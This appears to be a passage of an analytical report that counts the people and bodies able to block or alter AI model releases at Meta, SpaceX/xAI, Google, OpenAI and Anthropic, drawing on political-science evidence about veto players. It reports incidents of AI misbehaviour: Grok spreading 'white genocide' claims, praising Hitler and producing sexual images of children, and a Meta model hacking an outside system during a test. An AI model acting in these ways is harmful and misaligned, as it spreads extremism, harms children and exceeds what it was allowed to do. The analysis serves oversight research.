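| Starting a large training run | 0 | 0 | 1 person: Amodei | Management chose the November delay and can end it. If the board must agree to end it, the formal count is 1 and the group is 4 people, or 3 if a seat is empty and Amodei breaks ties |
| Altering a model | 0 | 0 | 1 person: Amodei or a delegate | The change is too small to need a new assessment. If it isn't, the figures for public release may apply |
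| Public release | 1: the Responsible Scaling Officer | 0 or 1 | 1 person if Amodei can replace the officer at will, or 2 if he can't: Amodei and the officer | The current policy still requires the officer's agreement. If it doesn't, the formal count is 0. If the safety and risk committee must also approve, the formal count rises by 1 and the group by 2 people |

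## Counts where founders hold the votes: Meta, SpaceX and Google

Anthropic's co-founders need four of their seven votes to use their controlling share. One person controls most of the votes at Meta, and another does at SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Two people together control most of the votes at Google's parent company, Alphabet. They have this control because their shares carry more votes than those sold to the public, usually ten times as many. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 also had more than one class of stock.

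### How a small stake controls a board

Suppose a founder owns a fraction s of a company's stock, all of it with ten votes a share, and everyone else's stock has one vote a share. The founder's fraction of the votes is

10s / (10s + 1 − s),

which is more than half whenever s is greater than 1/11. A founder can therefore outvote everyone else with just over 9 per cent of the stock.

According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder, chairman and chief executive, held about 342 million of its 2.54 billion shares in April 2026. That was 13.5 per cent of the stock but 60.8 per cent of the votes. If the shares he sold lost their extra votes, he could sell almost a third of his stake and still hold a majority of the votes.

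Outside shareholders don't have enough votes to end this arrangement. The investors who proposed equal votes in 2026 say that 88 per cent of outside shareholders supported the idea in 2025, but that would be only about 34 per cent of all the votes. Barchart reports that outside investors' proposals failed again at the May 2026 meeting.

Meta elects its whole board every year, so Zuckerberg can replace a director who opposes him by the next annual meeting. Eleven of the twelve people nominated in 2026 counted as independent under Nasdaq's rules, meaning the board had found no relationship that would interfere with their judgement. Independence in this sense does not depend on who can remove them. A committee of independent directors must recommend anyone the board nominates, so it could refuse to recommend someone Zuckerberg wanted. But shareholders can nominate candidates too, and he has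 enough votes to elect his own.

The absorption rule removes such a board from the effective count because the person it is meant to check can choose and remove most of its members. This may be slightly unfair to Meta's directors, who have legal duties to the company and all its shareholders. In November 2025, Zuckerberg and other current and former directors agreed to a $190 million settlement in a shareholder lawsuit over privacy. A director who feared another lawsuit might oppose a reckless release and hold out until the next board election. But the directors could only delay Zuckerberg, and no published rule requires their consent to a release.

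### Who approves a release at Meta

In April, Meta announced the current version of its safety framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can approve a model, ask for more tests or require stronger safeguards. Another passage requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment. The difference has little effect on the count of veto players, because the Chief AI Officer supervises the director.

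Zuckerberg created the senior position in June 2025 and gave it to Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI, according to Fortune (2025). Wang has a formal veto over releases, but it is not a real check on Zuckerberg, who can replace him. The board oversees product and regulatory compliance, but the framework doesn't give it a vote on a model.

The framework covers several kinds of deployment, including publishing a model's weights, so the same officer can approve a step that Meta can't reverse. Meta can also try a model on a limited share of users after only a preliminary assessment.

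Meta is developing a procedure that would protect employees who report breaches of the framework or "decline to engage in unlawful conduct". Protection for refusing work is unusual in these policies, but it may not help an employee who objects to a dangerous but legal release.

### Musk's control of SpaceX

SpaceX acquired xAI, which makes Grok, in February 2026 and offered shares to the public in June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put Elon Musk's voting power after the offering at about 82.3 per cent if the banks bought all the extra shares available to them, which SpaceX later confirmed they had. The holders of ten-vote shares elect a majority of the board by themselves, and all the shareholders together elect the rest, so Musk can choose every director.

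Musk is also harder to dismiss than Zuckerberg. Only holders of ten-vote shares can remove him as chief executive, as chairman or from the board, and he controls those votes (Fortune, 2026). Overseers of investment funds objected in a letter that he would have to vote against himself to be removed. Boards at other founder-led companies usually keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. SpaceX's directors seem to lack this power, which OpenAI's board used against Sam Altman in 2023.

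In the safety framework that took effect on 30 June, xAI (2026) promises to release a model only if its risks are acceptable, but doesn't say who decides whether they are. The previous version (xAI, 2025) set two numerical limits. Grok had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on a test of whether models lie under pressure. The new version has no such limits, which leaves more to the judgement of whoever decides.

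Even written limits may not have restrained the company much. *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (Drew, 2025) reports that xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in breach of a policy it had just published. *XAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that a former engineer has sued xAI, claiming it fired him after he raised safety concerns. If he is right, xAI employees who object to a decision risk being fired.

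### The changes to Grok's instructions

In February 2025, users found that Grok's standing instructions told it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone to confirm it. xAI removed the instruction after users complained but did not say how long it had been in place.

Somebody changed Grok's instructions again at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. According to xAI's statement, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic in its replies on the social network X. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. The replies had largely stopped by the next day.

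xAI called the modification unauthorised and said that whoever made it had got around the company's review process. It did not name the person. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had often made similar claims, but there is no public evidence that he ordered the change.

The company promised extra checks so that employees couldn't alter the instructions without review. It also said it would publish the instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

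xAI did publish them, so outsiders could see in early July that it had told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a separate update to the bot's code, which it said had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok echo extremist posts by users. It did not call this update unauthorised. Reviewers may have approved it, or the promised review may not have covered that kind of code.

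Little is known about how xAI has reviewed such changes since then. The June 2026 framework lists Grok's standing instructions among the safeguards against misuse but does not name anyone who must approve changes to them. Under the framework, releasing an updated model "may" lead to a smaller evaluation, but xAI might not count an edit to the instructions as an updated model.

New Mexico sued Musk and his companies over a different failure in December 2026. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reports the state's allegations that Grok produced sexual pictures of real children who live there and that employees' warnings were ignored. If that is true, employees could warn about the problem but couldn't make the company fix it.

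A count of veto players over public release would have missed the changes to Grok's instructions. Even if xAI had needed the consent of five independent bodies to release Grok, someone could still have rewritten the released model's instructions at 3.15 a.m. without asking any of them. The formal count for alteration that night was one, because xAI had a review process, but the effective count was zero, because one person with the right access could make the change alone.

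If xAI's account is correct, that person didn't need Musk's agreement either. Controlling a company's shares doesn't stop an engineer who can edit a file, so an analyst should find out who has the technical access to alter a model as well as who has the authority. An advantage of easy access is that xAI could undo the change quickly. A company that requires several people to approve new instructions could still let any one of them restore the previous version.

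### Two founders and a chief executive at Google

No single shareholder has a majority of the votes at Alphabet. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, each have roughly a quarter. Together they have about 52 per cent of the votes while owning less than 11 per cent of the company, according to a 2026 shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* require a director to win a majority of the voting power present at the meeting. Holders of about 91 per cent of the votes took part in the June 2026 meeting, which gave the founders about 57 per cent of the votes present, enough to choose the whole board if they vote together.

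If Page and Brin disagree, neither can choose the board alone. If each had 26 per cent of the votes and everyone else had 48 per cent, either founder could win with just over half of the remaining votes. Outside shareholders, who can never outvote both founders together, would decide between them. The directors would also become more independent, because neither founder could replace them without outside help. It therefore makes sense to treat Page and Brin as one controlling holder only while they agree.

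The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is not a founder. Alphabet (2026) nominated him, Page and Brin to its ten-member board, and the two founders could have him replaced. If he wanted to release a dangerous model, they could stop him, whereas no one inside Meta or SpaceX has comparable power over Zuckerberg or Musk. But Page and Brin would have to learn of the release in time and agree to intervene. No published rule requires their consent, or that of the Risk & Compliance Committee that the board created in October 2025, according to Quartr's *Alphabet (GOOG) Proxy filing summary* (2026).

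Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has its own review councils. The February 2025 version of its safety framework covered models that reached a "critical capability level", meaning that they might cause severe harm without safeguards. DeepMind could put such a model on general release only after an appropriate governance body had judged the case for its safety to be adequate. The framework's examples of such bodies were DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and a Google compliance council. This was a conditional veto on paper, but the later version no longer names the councils.

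The councils don't appear to be very independent. Google has described the AGI Safety Council, led by the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, as making recommendations. In 2025 DeepMind's chief operating officer co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. Pichai might find it hard to push out someone of Legg's standing, but no public rule prevents him from overruling either council. Neither council is publicly known to have blocked a release that management wanted, though Google could easily have kept such a case private.

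Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years seeking a legal structure that would make them more independent of Google, and that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind instead has councils that are part of the company they are supposed to check.

### What founder control protects

Meta's board defends unequal voting rights by saying they let the company "focus on the long term". The same argument applies to AI safety, because a founder with a majority of the votes can delay a profitable model without worrying that investors will replace the board. Developers have committed so much money to computing that investors might well object to a long pause.

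The financial evidence is fairly favourable to founders. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Companies with unequal voting shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class of shares trailed them by 2.4 points. But the founders of the most promising companies may be the ones who can demand extra votes, and share prices are a poor measure of safety.

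However, a founder's votes also protect every other decision, including a decision to release a dangerous model. Investors are not always less cautious than founders. According to the investors who proposed equal votes, Meta lost $214 billion in market value in October 2025 because of alarm over its AI spending. Zuckerberg had the votes to ignore the shareholders who sold. They were presumably worried about money, not safety, but Meta would have built AI more slowly if it had given in to them.

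A company could protect its safety decisions more narrowly. Its charter could let an independent committee halt a release, and require a 75 per cent shareholder vote to overrule the committee or change its members. Ordinary majorities would decide everything else. Investors, or a founder with Zuckerberg's 60.8 per cent of the votes, would find it hard to punish the committee for an expensive delay. Musk, with 82.3 per cent, could still overrule it alone. Founders might object that such a committee could hold back useful models for years, which is a fair objection to any veto that is hard to remove.

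### The counts compared

The table assumes that Zuckerberg, Musk or Pichai wants to go ahead, and otherwise follows the rules of the OpenAI and Anthropic tables.

| Company and controlling votes | Public release | Alteration | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: Zuckerberg, 60.8% | Formal count 1, effective count 0. Smallest sufficient group: Zuckerberg | Formal count 0, effective count 0. Smallest sufficient group: Zuckerberg or a delegate | Meta's internal launch review doesn't cover changes to a model's instructions. If it does, the formal count for alteration is 1 |
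| SpaceX: Musk, 82.3% | Formal count 0, effective count 0. Smallest sufficient group: Musk | Formal count 0 or 1, effective count 0. Smallest sufficient group: Musk, or one employee who can get around the review | Musk can overrule whoever reviews changes to Grok. The formal count for alteration is 1 if the review promised in 2025 still exists |
| Google: Page and Brin, about 52% together | Formal count 1 above a risk threshold and 0 below it, effective count 0 or 1. Smallest sufficient group: Pichai, if he can overrule the reviewers | Formal count 0, effective count 0. Smallest sufficient group: Pichai or a delegate | Page and Brin don't intervene. If they agree with each other, they can overrule Pichai through the board |

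## Whether a higher count means more restraint

None of the five developers has more than one effective veto player over public release, so comparing them can't show whether a high count restrains a company more than a low one. Countries are a better test because their counts vary widely. Political scientists have checked whether governments with more veto players, or with veto players who disagree more, change the law less.

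### Evidence from lawmaking

Tsebelis (1999), in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, studied significant laws and decrees on working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries between 1981 and 1991. Governments passed fewer of them when the parties in power were further apart. They passed more when they stayed in office longer or differed more from the previous government. But there were only 75 such laws, and Ganghof's objection about the four exceptional governments still applies.

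*Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017), a much larger study, gave a less favourable result. Assistants read more than 1,000 reports on thirteen countries, written mainly for investors and officials, and recorded about 5,600 reforms over twenty years. The study then compared the number of reforms each year with the distance between the governing parties furthest to the left and right. Across all governments, distance had no clear effect on the number of reforms, but governments introduced about a quarter more reforms in recession years.

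Distance did matter in minimal winning cabinets, which are coalitions that would lose their majority if any party left. In these coalitions, the predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year when the parties were closest together to 14 when they were furthest apart. Distance had no such effect in coalitions with more parties than they needed for a majority, or in minority governments, which depend on opposition votes. Angelova and colleagues suggest that researchers have been counting the wrong players, because a party that the coalition can do without may have no veto, while an opposition party may have one.

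Dividing data into groups often produces patterns by chance, but there was good reason to expect this one, and Tsebelis's 1999 data had already shown a similar pattern. The finding supports removing nominal vetoes from an AI developer's count, because counting every committee on the organisation chart would probably predict little.

### Stability and restraint

Using an index covering up to 157 countries between 1960 and 1994, Henisz found that economies grew faster under constrained governments. The effect was about as large as that of a similar improvement in life expectancy. Henisz argues that investors are more willing to pay for long projects when a government can't easily change taxes or regulations. This benefit comes from predictability, which doesn't require restraint, since a reckless AI developer can also be predictable.

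Constraints can also preserve mistakes. Henisz's examples are Germany's labour-market rules and Brazil's public finances, which their governments found hard to reform. Tsebelis describes Daniel Treisman's study of inflation in 87 countries. It found that federal countries, which tend to have many veto players, mostly kept their existing inflation rates, whether low, as in rich countries, or high, as in many developing ones.

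A high count should likewise make an AI developer's current practice harder to change, whether the practice is withholding a model or continuing to run a faulty one.

### Why veto players rarely refuse

Even players with a real veto may hardly ever use it. In *Why Don't Veto Players Use Their Power?*, König and Junge (2009) examined 48 disputed proposals from the European Commission, which drafts EU laws. Using experts' estimates of what each member government wanted, they predicted that a government would vote no if it preferred the status quo, which gave 176 no votes out of 720. The governments voted no only 14 times, and all 48 proposals passed. Where the rules required unanimity, so that one no vote could block a proposal, they predicted 47 no votes and there were none.

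König and Junge offer two explanations. The Commission avoids proposals that would split the governments, and governments trade votes, accepting one law they dislike in return for another they want. To test the second explanation, they drew random bundles of up to ten proposals from the same policy area or period, 1,000 for each size. Most governments preferred the bundle to the status quo once it contained a few proposals. Trades could therefore have produced the agreement, but the test doesn't show that governments made them.

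An AI company's safety committee could make similar trades. It might approve a release it had doubts about in return for a larger security budget or a delay to a riskier model. A list of its refusals would not show that influence, so an analyst should also look for promises management made around the time of an approval.

### Vetoes that don't last

In *Equilibrium Veto Players*, Ganghof and Eppner (2016) asked why some countries abolish their veto institutions. Among 21 democracies between 1955 and 2015, they found eight such institutions, mostly upper houses of parliament. They scored each on six features that make it more restrictive, such as the power to dismiss the government.

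Six of the eight countries had restrictive institutions, and three of them (Belgium, Finland and Sweden) weakened or abolished theirs. Australia and Germany, whose upper houses were more permissive, made no major change. The restrictive institutions that survived, in Italy, Japan and the Netherlands, usually had much the same party majorities as the lower house. Finland's, by contrast, let a third of the members of parliament suspend a law until after the next election, and the country abolished this power in the late 1980s.

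Belgium doesn't fit the pattern well. Its two chambers matched more closely than any other country's, but it removed the senate's absolute veto while becoming a federation. The sample is also tiny. If three of the eight institutions had lost their powers at random, both permissive ones would have kept theirs 36 per cent of the time.

The evidence on how parties form governments is stronger. In 430 cases, a possible coalition was about 2.5 times as likely to take office if it controlled a restrictive veto institution, or 1.8 times after further adjustments. Controlling a permissive one made no clear difference. Politicians evidently try to get a powerful veto player on their side. A chief executive facing a strong safety committee could similarly weaken it or fill it with allies.

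Only a few changes at AI developers can be compared with this pattern, and most are at OpenAI. The replacement of most of its board after Altman's dismissal in November 2023 fits well, since the board had restricted a chief executive whose views it did not share. The history of its safety committee is less clear. Fortune (2024) reported that when OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, Altman was a member and its job was to make recommendations to the board. That September, OpenAI rebuilt the committee without him. According to The Decoder, it gained the power, along with the full board, to delay a release.

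The committee became more restrictive and survived. Ganghof and Eppner would explain this by the overlap between its members and the company's board, since most of them sat on both. But two cases are not enough to support a theory that can explain both a board's removal and a committee's survival. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI's preparedness team disappeared even though it had no veto. Google removed its councils from its published framework, but they may still exist.

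### A record of AI decisions

The table lists the best-documented cases from 2023 to 2026 in which someone stopped or delayed an AI model or project, asked a developer to do so, or let a model proceed despite concerns. But the main dispute of 2023 was about a chief executive, not a model.

| Date | Decision | Who stopped it or let it through |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI launched GPT-4o after a compressed safety review | Management. No body is known to have refused |
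| April 2025 | OpenAI released a GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts | Management. The testers had no veto |
| July 2025 | OpenAI delayed a model with downloadable weights | Altman announced the delay himself |
| By May 2026 | OpenAI's safety committee formally requested two delays | A separate body, but management did not resist |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricted access to Mythos | Unknown |
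| June 2026 | Anthropic's best models left the market for twenty days | A separate body, the US government |
| June 2026 | White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | A separate body made the request. It is unclear whether OpenAI could refuse |
| August 2026 | OpenAI slowed work on Astra | Management, under its own framework |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delayed pretraining | Management, as far as anyone has shown |
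| December 2026 | The NSA asked for a pause in cryptography research | The companies announced no pause |

The May 2024 entry is the weakest. According to a TechYes article, an unnamed OpenAI representative acknowledged the compressed schedule, while a spokesperson said the launch "didn't cut corners". The July 2025 delay was the second for OpenAI's open-weight model. In *OpenAI Pulls Brakes on Open-Weight AI Model*, Somatirtha quotes Altman as saying the company needed more time for safety tests.

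The White House asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners before releasing it more widely. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

A separate body clearly stopped something in only one of the eleven cases, the removal of Anthropic's models. The committee's requests could be a second case, if OpenAI would otherwise have gone ahead. Management seems to have chosen restraint in three cases, and nobody outside knows who decided in another two.

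This record can't test the measure. Seven of the cases involve only OpenAI, perhaps only because more is known about it, and none involve Meta, SpaceX or Google. The most successful vetoes may also be missing, since a company has little reason to announce a model that its committee stopped in private.

### Why self-restraint isn't evidence of a check

A check is useful when the person in charge wants to go ahead and can't. When that person chooses to wait, the result may be just as safe, but the choice is little evidence of what would happen if they changed their mind. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra while saying it would eventually release the model. The people who decided on the pause could also decide when to end it.

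Suppose a cautious chief executive would delay a doubtful release 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the safety committee had a real veto. An outsider who sees a delay then learns nothing about the committee's power. Now suppose an eager chief executive would delay 10 per cent of the time alone, but 70 per cent if the committee had a real veto. A delay is then seven times as likely with a veto as without one, so it is good evidence that the veto works.

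Some apparent self-restraint may be the effect of a check, because management may have dropped a plan that it expected a veto player to block. An early launch plan, or testimony about one, would be much better evidence of this than the announcement of a delay.

### Bodies that think alike

A company's veto players may agree because they share the same beliefs. Suppose the chief executive, the safety officer and most of the directors all believe that the world is safer if their company stays ahead of less careful ones. Any of them could block a release, but none of them will if they expect a rival to launch something similar. A past veto doesn't prove that a body is still a check because, as Henisz points out, its majority may have changed sides since then.

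One reply is that people with the same aims can still disagree about a particular release, as Ganghof's example of the German judges suggests. Members also change, so a body that agrees with everything this year could become an obstacle next year.

The objection still largely holds for the effective count, which merges bodies only when they share members or a controller. A count of three could mean three bodies that judge independently or three that all judge alike. A count of zero is easier to interpret because it means no one can block the decision.

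### Shared blame and slow repairs

Adding approvals can make each approver less careful. In the earlier example, four reviewers each had a 0.3 chance of catching a dangerous release, which gave them a 0.76 chance together if they judged independently. If each relies on the others and the individual chance falls to 0.1, their combined chance falls to 0.34, barely above the 0.3 chance of one careful reviewer. These figures are invented. A company could reduce the problem by making each reviewer responsible for a different risk and recording their reasons.

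Requiring many approvals can also delay an urgent repair. The usual cautionary example is Poland's *liberum veto*, which let a single member of parliament end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Under Augustus III (1733–1763), only one session passed any laws. Foreign powers bribed members to use the veto, which was cheap because one member was enough. Poland abolished the veto in 1791, but by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up the whole country.

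The political scientist Michael Munger, who reviewed Tsebelis's book for the Independent Institute, is not sure that the veto caused Poland's downfall, though he says most people blame it. He thinks a weak government may not be the worst way for a country to fail. Poland also had powerful neighbours who might have attacked it anyway. The bribery is still a warning for AI companies, because if any one of five people can block a security fix, an attacker or competitor needs to influence only one of them.

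The Polish veto was also unusually broad, because one objection could undo a whole session's work. A company can avoid this by letting a committee block a release but not a security fix. This is another reason to count veto players separately for each decision.

Deadlock can also move power to people who are not counted as veto players. Tsebelis argues that courts and officials gain freedom when politicians can't agree to overrule them, and cites the US Supreme Court's decisions on school desegregation. If three bodies in a company can't agree on a new rule for a model's behaviour, the engineers who interpret the old rule may decide what the model does.

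### Rivals

A veto inside one developer doesn't stop the others. Anthropic made this argument in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. According to Axios, Anthropic wrote in its new policy that one company pausing while others went on without strong protections "could result in a world that is less safe".

Suppose five developers could each build the same dangerous model, and each has a 90 per cent chance of blocking its own release. If the five decisions are independent, the chance that nobody releases the model is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. If each developer has only a 50 per cent chance of blocking, the chance falls to 3 per cent. A strong veto at one company makes little difference if the other four have weak ones. Only a body with power over all five, such as a government, could stop the model everywhere.

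A single company's veto can still prevent the harm that its own model would cause. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). An outside testing company had configured the test wrongly, so the model could reach the internet. Someone at Meta with the power to block the test until the setup was safe could have prevented the attack, whatever Meta's rivals were doing. Even when a rival will eventually release a similar model, delaying a release may give others time to fix the software that such models could attack.

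The objection therefore limits what we can infer from a count, because a count measures only who controls one developer. A single poorly checked company could still endanger the world even if all the others were well checked.

### What would count against the measure

The clearest evidence against the measure would be a finding that developers with high effective counts override safety objections as often as developers with low ones. Testing this would take many more cases. If developers with low counts overrode 60 per cent of objections and those with high counts overrode 30 per cent, researchers would need about 42 objections in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

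Researchers would also have to publish each company's count before looking at its decisions. Otherwise, they could call a veto nominal after seeing the company override it. Comparing override rates could also mislead, because staff may object more often where objections work. A company with strong vetoes could therefore get more trivial objections and have good reason to override more of them.

Research on constitutions suggests a different test. Using data on 94 democracies, Tsebelis found that an easily amended constitution is necessary for major amendments but doesn't guarantee them, since politicians may not want any. Similarly, restraint should vary widely among developers with low counts, because some leaders are cautious and others aren't. It should vary less among developers with high counts, which should make few releases that any of their veto players strongly opposed. If restraint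 varied equally in both groups, the count would be a poor measure of it.

A new law could provide a better test. If Congress passed the MONITOR Act, the count for public release would rise by one on the same day at every American developer the law covered. If the Act required a licence only for public release, the count for internal deployment would stay the same. Researchers could then compare how often developers delayed, changed or abandoned each kind of deployment before and after the law. If public releases changed no more than internal ones, even when the regulator had serious objections, the extra veto player would have made no visible difference.
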